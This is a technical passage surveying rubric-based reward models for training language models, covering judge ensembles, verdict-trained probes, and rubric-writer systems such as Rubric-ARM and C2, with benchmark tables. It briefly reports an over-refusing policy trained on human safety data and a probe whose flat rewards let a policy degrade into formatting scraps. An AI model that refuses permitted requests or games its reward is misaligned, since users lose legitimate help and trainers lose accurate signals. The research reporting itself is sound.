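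Jia and colleagues tested whether comparing answers works better than scoring them one at a time, using the same guidance and the same judge, Qwen3-235B, for both. Averaged over four benchmarks of preference pairs, accuracy was 89.4% with comparison and 86.1% with separate scoring. The advantage was largest on Chinese user preferences (82.3% against 76.2%) and small on JudgeBench (91.6% against 90.9%). A good part of the advantage comes from showing the judge the answers before it writes the criteria. When it wrote criteria from the prompt alone, accuracy on the Chinese preferences fell to 75.5%. Jia and colleagues had also used language-model judges to help mark apparent label errors in that dataset, and this may favour methods that use such judges.

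They then trained the same policy with three different rewards. The average score on five benchmarks was 68.4 with a conventional reward model, 69.4 with OpenRS scoring each answer separately, and 71.3 with OpenRS comparing answers. More than two thirds of the total gain came from one benchmark, JudgeMark, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, the score fell from 82.2 to 81.2. The method also requires a lot of computation. The judge ran on 128 graphics processors, and scoring took 45% of each training step's time.

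### Combining several judges

A developer can also average verdicts across judges. If two judges make independent errors of the same size, averaging halves the error variance. Judges often share errors, though, and averaging does not remove those, so adding a second judge usually reduces the variance by less than half.

To measure how much the choice of judge matters during training, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical prompts with five different judges, using the same rubrics each time. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating. The resulting policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on the English part of HealthBench, compared with 0.257 before training. The improvement with the worst judge was therefore about half the improvement with the best.

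Their method for combining two judges, RaRE, uses both the confidence of each judge and the disagreement between them. A judge that gives a rating from 1 to 5 assigns a probability to each number. RaRE takes the average of that distribution as the judge's rating and calculates a confidence of

confidence = 1 / (1 + variance of the distribution)

Suppose one judge assigns a probability of 1 to a rating of 4, and another assigns equal probability to 2 and 4. The first has a rating of 4 and a confidence of 1. The second has a rating of 3, a variance of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. The combined rating, weighted by confidence, is (1 × 4 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5 = 3.67, whereas a plain average would be 3.5. Dividing by 5 gives a reward of 0.73.

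If the judges' ratings of an answer differ by more than a set amount, about 1.2 points in the medical experiments, RaRE drops that answer from the update. It replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the answers it kept, so that the dropped answer's advantage is zero.

| Judge or judges used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 |
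| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average, disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence, disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

Neither plain averaging nor weighting by confidence alone beat the better of the two judges. Only the versions that dropped cases where the judges disagreed beat every judge used alone. GPT-4o mini also graded the final test, which could have favoured policies trained with it, but RaRE still came first when a model from another family graded the same answers.

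The size of the gain is less certain than it appears in the table. When Liu and colleagues varied the cut-off for disagreement and tested on 1,000 prompts, dropping about 5% of answers raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but dropping about 2% lowered it to 0.273. Leaving out so few answers seems unlikely to do that much harm, so chance differences between training runs may be large. The confidence intervals for HealthBench cover variation between prompts, not between runs. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, where Liu and colleagues trained each model five times, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

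Dropping disagreements also removes cases where one judge is right. Liu and colleagues warn that these may include answers with a safety problem that only one judge noticed. If both judges make the same mistake, the answer stays in the update with the wrong reward.

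## Training a reward model on verdicts

Once a cheaper model has learned to reproduce a judge's verdicts, it can replace the judge while the policy trains.

### The two losses

The reward model predicts a probability p that an answer meets a criterion. Its label is the judge's verdict c, which is 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met". Training minimises the cross-entropy, averaged over all examples:

verdict loss = −[c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)]

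The Bradley-Terry loss for a preference label depends instead on the scores of two answers:

preference loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose that, partway through training, a reward model trained on preferences already scores answer A to the woman with diabetes 2 points above answer B. Another model, trained on verdicts, makes the predictions in the table below. The last column shows the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the model's output, which is an answer's score for the first model and the log-odds of "met" for the second.

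| Label | Current prediction | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | A ahead by 2 | 0.13 | A +0.12, B −0.12 |
| A gives the warning signs: met | 0.9 | 0.11 | +0.1 |
| A uses plain language: not met | 0.8 | 1.61 | −0.8 |
| B reassures about needles: met | 0.6 | 0.51 | +0.4 |
| B has no invented medical facts: not met | 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.9 |

The reward model already ranks A above B, so further training on the preference label would change it little, even if it ranks A first only because A is longer. The verdict loss is still large for two of the labels, because the reward model scores A's technical wording as plain language and does not detect B's false claim about insulin. Correcting the first error lowers A's reward, although A is the better answer.

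The verdict loss also works on one answer at a time, so a developer can use answers that aren't paired with another. Preference pairs are harder to use for training a judge that scores each answer separately. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) points out that they don't directly supervise such a judge.

A reward model trained with cross-entropy minimizes its loss by predicting how often the judge marks a criterion as met in similar cases. With the error rates used earlier (10% false positives and 7% false negatives), a model that learned these frequencies perfectly would predict 0.93 for met criteria and 0.10 for unmet ones. A would score 0.72 and B 0.52, the same averages as before, but without the random scatter of individual verdicts. The reward model's scores can therefore be more consistent than the judge's, though it will still learn the judge's systematic mistakes.

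*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a small judge, ReVeR, trained on records of a larger model's judging. With five judgements per answer, ReVeR picked the better of two answers 73% to 74% of the time on average, compared with 71.7% for the larger model with one judgement per answer. The unequal number of judgements makes the comparison unfair, but five from a small model may well be cheaper than one from a large model.

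### Where the criterion goes

A reward model can take the criterion as input along with the question and the answer. It can then judge answers on criteria that were not in its training data, which matters when every prompt has its own rubric. However, it must run once for each criterion.

Another design has a fixed set of outputs, one per attribute. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model for HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A linear layer on top of a language model turns the model's internal representation of the answer into five numbers, and training minimises their squared distance from the human ratings. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents ArmoRM, which has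 19 such outputs and a small network that uses the prompt to set the weight of each attribute. Safety can therefore count for more on a dangerous request than on a mathematics problem. The attribute outputs are trained on ratings, and the weighting network is trained on preference pairs.

A reward model with a separate output for each attribute can score all the attributes in one pass, but it has no output for a criterion specific to one prompt, such as whether an answer names two warning signs of low blood sugar. Each output also needs many training examples. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) trained separate outputs for the instruction types in IFEval and dropped 10 of the 25 because each had fewer than 100 examples. Most criteria in a rubric written for one prompt appear only once, so they have too few examples to train their own outputs.

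A scalar reward model trained on pairs ranked by their verdict totals doesn't need a rubric when it scores new answers, so it takes the least compute to run of these designs. It also loses the most information. The ArmoRM paper notes that a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

### A small model trained on GPT-4o's verdicts

Xie and colleagues ran the most direct test of verdicts as labels, using reward models that take the criterion as input. They built two datasets and used GPT-4o to produce every verdict.

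PointRubric starts from prompts in OpenRubrics. GPT-4o condensed each prompt's rubric to two hard criteria, weighted 3 each, and four soft ones, weighted 1 each. Each prompt has four answers: one meant to meet the whole rubric, one that meets part of it, one that is deliberately irrelevant, and one from a model that never saw the rubric. Xie and colleagues kept only prompts whose best answer scored 10 out of 10 and whose worst scored 3 or less, which left 1,042 prompts, 4,168 answers and 25,008 verdicts. These best and worst answers are easier to judge than most answers a policy would write.

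RaR-Science-Static is closer to real training. It has 1,500 science questions, each with a reference answer and an answer from Qwen3-4B. Each rubric has 6 to 11 criteria.

A human annotator from the research team checked GPT-4o's labels by judging 600 answer–criterion pairs from PointRubric without seeing its verdicts. The annotator and GPT-4o agreed on 90.9% of the pairs, weighted by importance, and most disagreements were on soft criteria such as completeness and clarity. They also agreed on which answer was better in 48 of 50 pairs of answers, none of which GPT-4o had scored as a tie. Nobody checked the science labels this way.

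Xie and colleagues then compared three ways of getting a verdict from small Qwen3 models. The model could write its verdict, or they could compare its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". The third method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state:

p = sigmoid(u · h + b)

Here h is the list of the language model's activations after it has read the question, answer and criterion. Training fits the weights u and the constant b to GPT-4o's verdicts and leaves the language model unchanged.

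The table shows agreement with GPT-4o on the science questions, measured by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 for a verdict is high only when a judge finds most cases of that verdict and is usually right when it gives it, so a judge can't get a high macro-F1 by always giving the more common verdict. The last column gives scores for written verdicts after fine-tuning on GPT-4o's labels.

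| Qwen3 model | Written verdict | Yes/no probability | Linear probe | Written verdict, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 | 0.607 |
| 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 | 0.708 |
| 4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 | 0.673 |
| 8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 | 0.642 |

The 1.7B model scored 0.443 when it wrote its own verdicts and 0.835 with a probe. Part of this difference comes from training, since the probe had learned from GPT-4o's verdicts and the model had not. Fine-tuning the model closed a good part of the gap. It might have closed more if the training format had matched the test, but the model was trained to write verdicts for the whole rubric and tested on one criterion at a time. On PointRubric, the fine-tuned 1.7B model's written verdicts had a slightly higher weighted accuracy than the probe's (0.902 against 0.875).

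The untrained model's written verdicts erred mostly by being too lenient. False positives made up 33.7% of all its decisions on the science questions, and false negatives 4.2%. For the probe, the figures were 6.7% and 9.0%. One question asked how stars release energy, and the answer said only that hydrogen becomes helium through nuclear fusion. One criterion required the answer to explain that fusion converts mass into energy. The written verdict passed the answer, while the probe and GPT-4o failed it.

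A probe needs few labels. The 1.7B probe reached 0.805 with verdicts on 100 questions and 0.767 with verdicts on 50. Probes were less reliable outside their training data. The 1.7B probe's macro-F1 fell to 0.741 on a larger test set that added answers from two other model families. In a separate experiment, a probe trained on science scored 0.718 on medical rubrics, while one trained on medicine scored 0.782. These drops matter because a policy's answers also change during training.

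It isn't clear how much the frozen language model limits the probe. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* found that a fully fine-tuned model beat linear probes on every benchmark it tested. However, those probes had one output per fixed rule, whereas Xie and colleagues' probe reads the rule. Xie and colleagues also fitted probes to fine-tuned models, which brought little or no improvement on the science questions.

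### The probe as a reward

For reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues fitted new probes on 3,766 verdicts, which cost about $2.43. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 1,600 science questions, changing only the reward model between runs. GPT-4o then scored the policies on 100 other questions.

| Reward model | Policy's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
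| 0.6B probe | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

The 8B model with written verdicts needed 10.7 times as much judging time as the 1.7B probe, 25.0 hours against 2.3. Using the probe shortened the whole run by less, from 11 hours 12 minutes to 8 hours 52 minutes, because judging ran in parallel and the policy still had to write its answers. The intervals for the two policies overlap, and each result comes from one training run, so the experiment supports the claim that the probe is about as good a reward as the larger judge, but doesn't establish that it is better.

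The 8B probe agreed best with GPT-4o on fixed answers, but training with it produced the worst policy. Xie and colleagues examined eight groups of four answers from late in training, and the probe gave almost all of them a reward of 1. The average spread within a group was 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7B probe. Such small differences carry little information about quality, but GRPO can still turn them into full-sized updates. One answer from the resulting policy contained repeated scraps of chat formatting, and GPT-4o gave it a zero.

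The 1.7B probe may have had a milder form of the same problem. It gave the sampled training answers an average reward of 0.911, while GPT-4o gave the policy 0.643 on the test questions. The training and test questions differ, but the same comparison for the 8B written judge showed a smaller gap, 0.706 to 0.594.

GPT-4o supplied both the probe's labels and the final scores, so these results mainly show that a small model can copy GPT-4o's verdicts closely enough to train a policy that GPT-4o scores highly. The 8B judge was at a disadvantage because GPT-4o graded the test and the judge had not been trained on GPT-4o's verdicts. The probe matched GPT-4o on 84.3% of the science verdicts, but its agreement with people could be a good deal lower. If GPT-4o matched people on 90.9% of those verdicts, as it did on PointRubric, and the two sets of errors were independent, the probe would match people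 on about 78%.

Two checks that did not rely on GPT-4o give some evidence that the policy improved. In a blind comparison on 100 questions, a human annotator preferred the probe-trained policy 72 times and the untrained one 6 times, and called the rest ties or was unsure. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, which has an answer key, rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. Neither check compared the probe with the 8B judge or with a reward model trained on preferences.

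Probes can help train judges as well as policies. A judge that lists verdicts before choosing between two answers may fill in verdicts to fit a choice it has already made. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) counters this by using a separate model, trained on a teacher's verdicts, as a probe. The probe receives one criterion at a time, without the rest of the rubric or the final choice. The judge earns a reward when its verdicts match the probe's predictions. The probe stays frozen while the judge trains, so it can't shift toward the judge's verdicts.

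### Earlier comparisons with overall labels

Older projects compared labels for individual criteria with overall labels, though most used human labels. The earliest close match to today's method is the rule model in Sparrow, which Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. The model took a dialogue and one rule as input, such as a ban on threatening statements, and predicted whether Sparrow had broken the rule.

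The rule model detected violations better than a classifier that predicted only whether a dialogue broke any rule. Both learned from the same dialogues and human verdicts, but the classifier saw the verdicts merged into one label. The rule model reached an AUC of 0.85 and the classifier 0.77, where AUC is the probability that a model rates a random violating dialogue as riskier than a random harmless one. With half of the data, the rule model reached 0.81 and the classifier 0.69. This is good evidence that merging verdicts discards useful information. However, the rule model answered in words and the classifier used a linear output layer, so the labels were not the only difference. The overall label was also a judgement of harm, not a preference between answers.

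Glaese and colleagues found that people agreed with one another more when asked about specific rules than when asked about harm in general (chance-corrected agreement of 0.53 against 0.37). They trained their dialogue model, Sparrow, on the sum of a rule model's reward and an ordinary preference model's reward. Training on preferences alone led people to prefer Sparrow's answers more often, but it also made Sparrow break more rules.

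Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, came close to comparing error labels with preference labels at equal annotation time. Workers took about six minutes to mark the errors in one answer, and the same workers took about as long to compare four answers to the same question. Wu and colleagues trained one reward model for irrelevant or repetitive text, one for factual errors and one for missing information. A policy trained with these three reward models did better on all three kinds of error than a policy trained on the preferences.

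That advantage has at least two possible sources, one of which is the timing of rewards. The workers marked where each error was, so the policy could receive a reward after every sentence or part of a sentence, while the preference model scored only the complete answer. Timing alone can matter a great deal. In Wu and colleagues' experiment on toxic language, both runs used the same toxicity detector, but scoring each sentence lowered the average worst-case toxicity to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for scoring the whole text. Rubric verdicts usually apply to a complete answer, so they wouldn't bring this benefit.

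OpenAI's rule-based rewards are closer to modern rubrics because a language model gives the verdicts. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke a safety policy into yes/no statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental", and took the judge's probability for each one. They fitted weights for these probabilities on artificial answers with a known order, using the loss

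max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

where R is the rule score plus the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness. The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. There were only about 20 weights for each type of request, so roughly 300 prompts per type were enough.

The baseline policy used preference pairs made from human ratings of safety answers. In a human evaluation, the rule-trained policy avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and answered 97.0% of harmless requests. The human-data policy avoided unsafe content every time but answered only 84.7% of harmless requests. The F1 score, which combines the two rates, was 97.1 for the rule-trained policy and 91.7 for the human-data policy. A policy trained only for helpfulness scored 95.8, so the human-data policy's excessive refusals account for much of the gap between it and the rule-trained policy.

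Mu and colleagues avoided training a reward model on their rules, arguing that converting rules into comparison data can lose information about them. Their first policy trained on human data refused every harmless request in the test set because the comparisons contained too few low-ranked refusals. Pairs ranked by rubric totals carry the same risk. The risk should be smaller for a reward model trained on verdicts, because "refuses: yes" would be a separate label, but such a model also needs enough examples of bad refusals.

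ArmoRM's comparison is less informative because the data was not held constant. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known better answer, while the Bradley-Terry model it was built on scored 83.6, but ArmoRM also used ratings from eight datasets and preferences from ten. *UltraFeedback* (2023) comes nearer to a controlled comparison because a language model rated the same answers both as a whole and on separate aspects. With open preference datasets mixed in, a reward model trained on the aspect ratings was 1.1 percentage points more accurate than one trained on the overall scores.

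### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

The best-matched comparison of label formats uses HelpSteer2, for which annotators rated two answers to each prompt on the five attributes and then said which was better and by how much. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B separately on each kind of label and tested the resulting models on RewardBench.

| Labels used in training | Accuracy (%) |
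|---|---|
| Ratings on five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Preferences | 91.5 |
| Preferences, with the loss multiplied by their strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with strength | 93.7 |

Reward models trained on ratings scored about a point higher than those trained on plain preferences, but most of that advantage disappears when the preference loss accounts for how strong each preference is. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so chance alone can easily shift a score by half a point. The model trained on five attributes did no better than the one trained on helpfulness alone, so more labels per answer don't necessarily make a better reward model.

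The best result came from using both formats, probably because comparing answers side by side reveals differences that a five-point scale misses. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) tested a wider range of base models and found that those trained on HelpSteer2's ratings beat those trained on its preferences by a large margin. The preference data leaves out pairs that the annotators couldn't rank, so the two sets of models were not trained on exactly the same answers. The label format may also matter more for some base models than for a strong 70B model.

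Both HelpSteer2 studies use human labels and the same attributes for every prompt, so neither tests rubric verdicts. Ten attribute ratings per pair also take more work than one preference.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained the same reward model on a language model's rubric verdicts and on its preference labels, for the same answers and at equal cost. A direct comparison of the two would also change several things at once, because the verdict-trained model has a rubric to read and its judge looked at one criterion at a time. Training five reward models from the same starting model would separate these effects:

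| Training labels | Judge reads the rubric | Reward model reads the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | no | no |
| Preferences | yes | no |
| Preferences | yes | yes |
| Pairs ranked by their verdict totals | yes | yes |
| Individual verdicts | yes | yes |

Each row changes one thing from the row above. The last change matters most here because it shows what a reward model gains from training on the verdicts themselves instead of the order they imply.

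Comparing verdicts and preferences at equal cost would need a second set of runs. With eight criteria and one call per criterion for each answer, verdicts on a pair of answers take 16 calls. A preference takes two if the judge sees the answers in both orders. A budget of 80,000 calls would buy verdicts on 5,000 pairs or preferences on 40,000, before counting the cost of writing rubrics. A reward model trained on verdicts could outperform one trained on preferences for the same 5,000 pairs and still do worse than one trained on preferences for 40,000. If the judge returned all eight verdicts on an answer in one call, both methods would take two calls per pair, but the verdicts would probably be less accurate.

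The test labels should come from people who did not contribute to the training data, and should include both preferences and expert verdicts. Testing against the judge's own verdicts would favour the model trained to copy them. The experiment should also train several policies with each reward model and have people compare the policies' answers blind, since the 8B probe shows that the reward model with the best score on fixed answers can produce the worst policy.

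## Training rubric writers and judges on preference labels

Many rubric-based reward models are trained without labels on individual criteria. Their developers train a rubric writer and a judge on preference labels, so they test a rubric only by whether it leads the judge to choose the preferred response.

### OpenRubrics and Rubric-RM

Several later systems follow the approach of *OpenRubrics*, first released in October 2025. It takes prompts and answers from existing datasets. GPT-4.1 mini receives a prompt with its answers, ranked from best to worst, and writes criteria that explain the ranking.

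For the woman with diabetes, the model would receive answers A and B and the label "A is better". It would first turn the prompt's explicit demands into "hard rules", such as addressing her fear of low blood sugar. It would then list specific differences between the answers, for example that A gives the warning signs and B contains a false claim about insulin. Finally, it would rewrite each difference as a "principle" that could apply to any prompt, perhaps "The response supports its advice with accurate information."

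That last step makes the criteria harder to judge because the instructions rule out any criterion that mentions a concrete fact. The rubric therefore can't list which warning signs count, and the judge has to supply the medical knowledge.

The developers then filter the rubrics for consistency with the preference labels. A language model compares A and B using the new rubric, and the developers discard the rubric if the model picks B. When a prompt has more than two answers, the rubric must reproduce at least half of the pairwise labels, and the developers keep only the pairs whose labels it reproduces. A rubric can pass this filter without affecting the judge's choice. If a judge would pick the labelled answer 80% of the time without a rubric, about 80% of rubrics that have no effect on it will pass.

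The remaining data trains two copies of Qwen3-8B, which together make up the reward model Rubric-RM. One copy, the rubric writer, learns to produce the stored rubric from the prompt alone. The other, the judge, receives the prompt, the rubric and both answers. It identifies the most objective criterion, checks each answer against every criterion, and picks a winner. Both models learn by imitating stored examples.

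Rubric-RM picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, averaged over ten tests. Without this training, Qwen3-8B scored 57.7% when it wrote a rubric and used it to judge the answers.

### Rewarding the writer and the judge

Rubric-RM's writer imitates GPT-4.1 mini's rubrics whether or not they help its own judge. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, use the preference label as a reward instead. Their system, Rubric-ARM, starts with a writer and a judge trained by imitation, then alternates between two kinds of GRPO training:

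- **Judge.** The writer stays fixed. The judge gets a reward of 1 for picking the labelled answer, plus a bonus for working through every criterion in the required format.
- **Writer.** The judge stays fixed. The writer produces six rubrics for a prompt and gets a reward of 1 for each rubric that leads the judge to the labelled answer.

One preference label is a weak signal for a list of criteria, because a rubric with seven useful criteria and one irrelevant one can receive the same reward as a rubric with eight useful ones.

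Xu and colleagues train the judge first because the writer's updates are noisier. Let p be the probability that the judge picks the labelled answer with a given rubric, and let u be the gradient of the log-probability of writing that rubric. The variance of the writer's update is

E[p(1 − p)‖u‖²] + Var(p·u)

The first term comes from the judge's random choices and the second from differences between rubrics. When the writer stays fixed and each pair keeps one rubric, the judge's update has no equivalent of the second term. Training the writer before the judge lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 72.4%. Removing the format bonus instead lowered it from 74.8% to 72.6%, which suggests that rewarding the right choice isn't enough to make a judge apply the rubric carefully.

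Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM require two answers to compare, while Rubric-ARROW, released in May 2026, scores each answer separately. For each criterion, the score is the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false", and the reward is the weighted average of these scores.

To train this judge on preference labels, *RUBRIC-ARROW* has it score each answer several times. If the label favours A, each score for A earns a reward when it is above B's average, and each score for B earns a reward when it is below A's average. Suppose the true gap between the answers is Δ and repeated scores vary around their means with standard deviation σ. The probability that a score earns its reward is then

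Φ(Δ / (σ√(1 + 1/n)))

where n is the number of scores per answer and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap equals the standard deviation, this probability is 76% with one score per answer and 81% with four, and it can't exceed 84%. Averaging makes the reward more reliable, but most of the gain comes from the first few scores.

The rubric writer receives a reward when the preferred answer gets the higher score, minus a penalty for long or repetitive rubrics. Only this reinforcement stage relies on preference labels alone. The judge is first trained on verdicts from GPT-5 mini, filtered to keep only pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher total.

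Rubric-ARROW scored 73.1% on the same ten tests, up from 69.3% before reinforcement learning. Rubric-ARM scored 74.8%, so scoring answers separately reduces accuracy only slightly. Using probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts put 98 of 140 tied pairs in the right order on InfoBench, but only 68 of 115 on IFBench, about the same as random numbers (67).

### Changing how the criteria are found

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, argue that criteria written in one step are often redundant. In their system, a large model, Qwen3-235B, first analyses each answer, choosing the aspects that matter for the prompt and supporting each observation with a passage from the instruction and one from the answer. It then compares the two analyses and writes a short rubric that accounts for the difference. The rubrics that pass the usual consistency filter are used to train a smaller rubric writer,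 which reads the prompt and both answers.

The rubric writer needs little training data. With an untrained Qwen3-8B as the judge, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 85.6% with a writer trained on 1,000 examples and 86.0% with one trained on 12,000. In a separate comparison, Qwen3-8B scored 76.4% without a rubric, 79.0% with rubrics from a writer trained on one-step criteria, and 85.8% with CDRRM's rubrics.

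Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, also train on bad rubrics. For each labelled pair, a base model writes 16 rubrics and judges the pair with each of them. They measure the margin

m = log P(labelled answer) − log P(other answer)

both with the rubric and without it. A rubric counts as helpful if it gives a positive margin that is also larger than the margin without a rubric. It counts as misleading if it gives a negative margin that is also lower than the margin without one. This is stricter than the filter in OpenRubrics because a rubric that changes nothing doesn't qualify as helpful.

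DPO then trains the writer to prefer the most helpful rubric for each pair over the most misleading one. The judge learns to state whether a rubric is helpful or misleading before it picks an answer. If it labels a rubric misleading at test time, the system discards that pick and runs the judge again without the rubric. With Qwen3-8B, the full system averaged 83.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 80.7% when Kawabata and Sugawara left the misleading rubrics out of training.

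Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, keep a shared bank of criteria instead of writing a new rubric for every prompt. A judge compares two answers on each criterion and returns a number z. It is +1 if only the first answer passes, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise, with 0.25 added or subtracted depending on which answer is better. A small network reads the prompt and selects the relevant criteria. The system then computes

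F = α₁w₁z₁ + α₂w₂z₂ + … + α_M w_M z_M

where α is the network's weight for a criterion on this prompt and w is the criterion's general weight. With the preferred answer first, the main part of the training loss is log(1 + e^(−F)). This is the Bradley-Terry loss with F in place of the difference between two scores, so the preference labels determine how much each criterion counts.

Suppose the network selects three criteria for the diabetes question, with combined weights of 0.5 for warning signs, 0.2 for plain language and 0.3 for the reason for insulin. Only A passes the first, only B passes the second, and both pass the third, on which A is slightly better. Then F = 0.5 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 1.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.45, which gives a 61% probability of preferring A. Training on the label "A is better" raises the weight for warning signs and lowers the weight for plain language. If labellers on similar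 prompts mostly prefer the plainer answer, the weight for plain language rises and the weight for warning signs falls.

After each round of training, the system finds the pairs it ranks wrongly, or correctly by only a small margin. Sun and colleagues call these support pairs, after the support vectors that define the boundary in a support vector machine. A language model writes plausible but worse answers to the prompts in these pairs, and the new comparisons yield more criteria. The system then removes criteria that are redundant or rarely useful. At test time, it selects the six highest-weighted criteria for the prompt before seeing the answers, then applies them.

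### Results beside models trained without rubrics

The table compares each system with a reward model trained without rubrics. Figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly, except in C2's tests on RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four answers. On JudgeBench, a pair counts as correct only if the judge gets it right with the answers in both orders. The ten tests cover general chat, and half of them also cover explicit instructions such as word limits.

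| Rubric system | Benchmark | Score | Model trained without rubrics | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM, 8B | Average of ten tests | 70.1 | RRM-7B | 57.8 |
| Rubric-ARM, 8B | Average of ten tests | 74.8 | RRM-7B | 57.8 |
| Rubric-ARROW, 8B | Average of ten tests | 73.1 | RRM-7B | 57.8 |
| Rubric-RM, 8B | RM-Bench | 62.2 | Skywork-Reward, 8B | 70.1 |
| Rubric-ARM, 8B | WritingPreferenceBench | 63.2 | Skywork-Reward, 8B | 53.1 |
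| Rubric-ARM, 8B | RubricBench | 48.6 | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 61.0 |
| CDRRM, 8B | Average of RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB | 87.0 | BR-RM, 8B | 85.2 |
| C2, 8B | Average of RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench | 78.5 | Same base model and labels | 74.7 |
| Support Vector Rubrics, 120B judge | RubricBench | 82.8 | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 61.0 |

The large gaps in the first three rows are partly due to a weak baseline, RRM-7B, which reasons about two answers before choosing and is very sensitive to their order. Xu and colleagues found that reversing the order cut its accuracy on PPE-IFEval, one of the ten tests, from 75.8% to 29.6%. Rubric-ARM's accuracy changed by less than a point, but its developers had shuffled the answers during training, which could also be done for a model without rubrics. RM-R1-7B, a model of similar size, averaged 61.7% on the ten tests, but it isn't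 a clean comparison because Liu and colleagues class the RM-R1 models as rubric-based.

Skywork-Reward, which gives each answer a single score, beat Rubric-RM on RM-Bench. CDRRM's average is 7.1 points above Skywork-Reward's 79.9%, but CDRRM scores slightly lower on RewardBench (92.0% to 92.5%). CDRRM is far ahead on the hard part of RM-Bench (81.0% to 46.6%), where the worse answer has the more attractive style. It leads BR-RM, a model that reasons about its choices, by only 1.8 points.

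C2 offers the best-controlled comparison. Kawabata and Sugawara trained the same base model on the same 5,000 preference labels with and without rubrics. Rubrics raised the average score by 3.8 points for Qwen3-8B and by 3.3 for Tulu3-8B. C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens per judgement, but it still scored about two points higher on RewardBench when the model without rubrics used the extra tokens for majority voting. The amount of training still differed, because C2 turned the 5,000 labels into about 14,300 training examples for Qwen3-8B.

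Skywork-Reward-V2 is a poor comparison for Support Vector Rubrics because the models differ in size. A better one is GPT-OSS-120B, the judge that Support Vector Rubrics uses. On RubricBench, this judge scored 55.2% without a rubric, 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself and 83.1% with the human rubrics. The learned criteria therefore provide almost all the benefit of human rubrics, except on safety questions, where the judge scored 83.8% with the learned criteria and 92.5% with the human rubrics.

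This result is surprising because the human rubrics were written for each prompt, while the learned criteria come from a shared bank. It may be because the worse answers in RubricBench have recurring faults, such as a confident tone that hides a missed requirement, and a few general criteria can catch many of them.

Rubric-ARM scored below chance on the same benchmark. When Sun and colleagues replaced its judge with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model, accuracy rose only to 52.0%. GPT-OSS-120B does slightly better on these pairs with no rubric, even though Rubric-ARM's writer had learned from preference labels which rubrics lead to the right choice.

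### Whether the rubric explains the preference

Preference labels are a sensible way to train rubric writers because they are plentiful and teach the writer to choose criteria that help identify the preferred response, not ones that merely sound reasonable. What the writer learns can also carry over to new tasks. Rubric-ARM beat Skywork-Reward by ten points on a benchmark of creative and professional writing, although neither model had trained on that domain.

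Some preference labels come from reward models or programs rather than people. For its science and medical prompts, *OpenRubrics* used two existing reward models to rank the answers, then labeled the top answer as preferred and the bottom one as rejected. For some instruction-following prompts, it used programs to check which answers met the requirements. A rubric that reproduces a reward model's ranking may reflect only how that model scores answers, including its biases.

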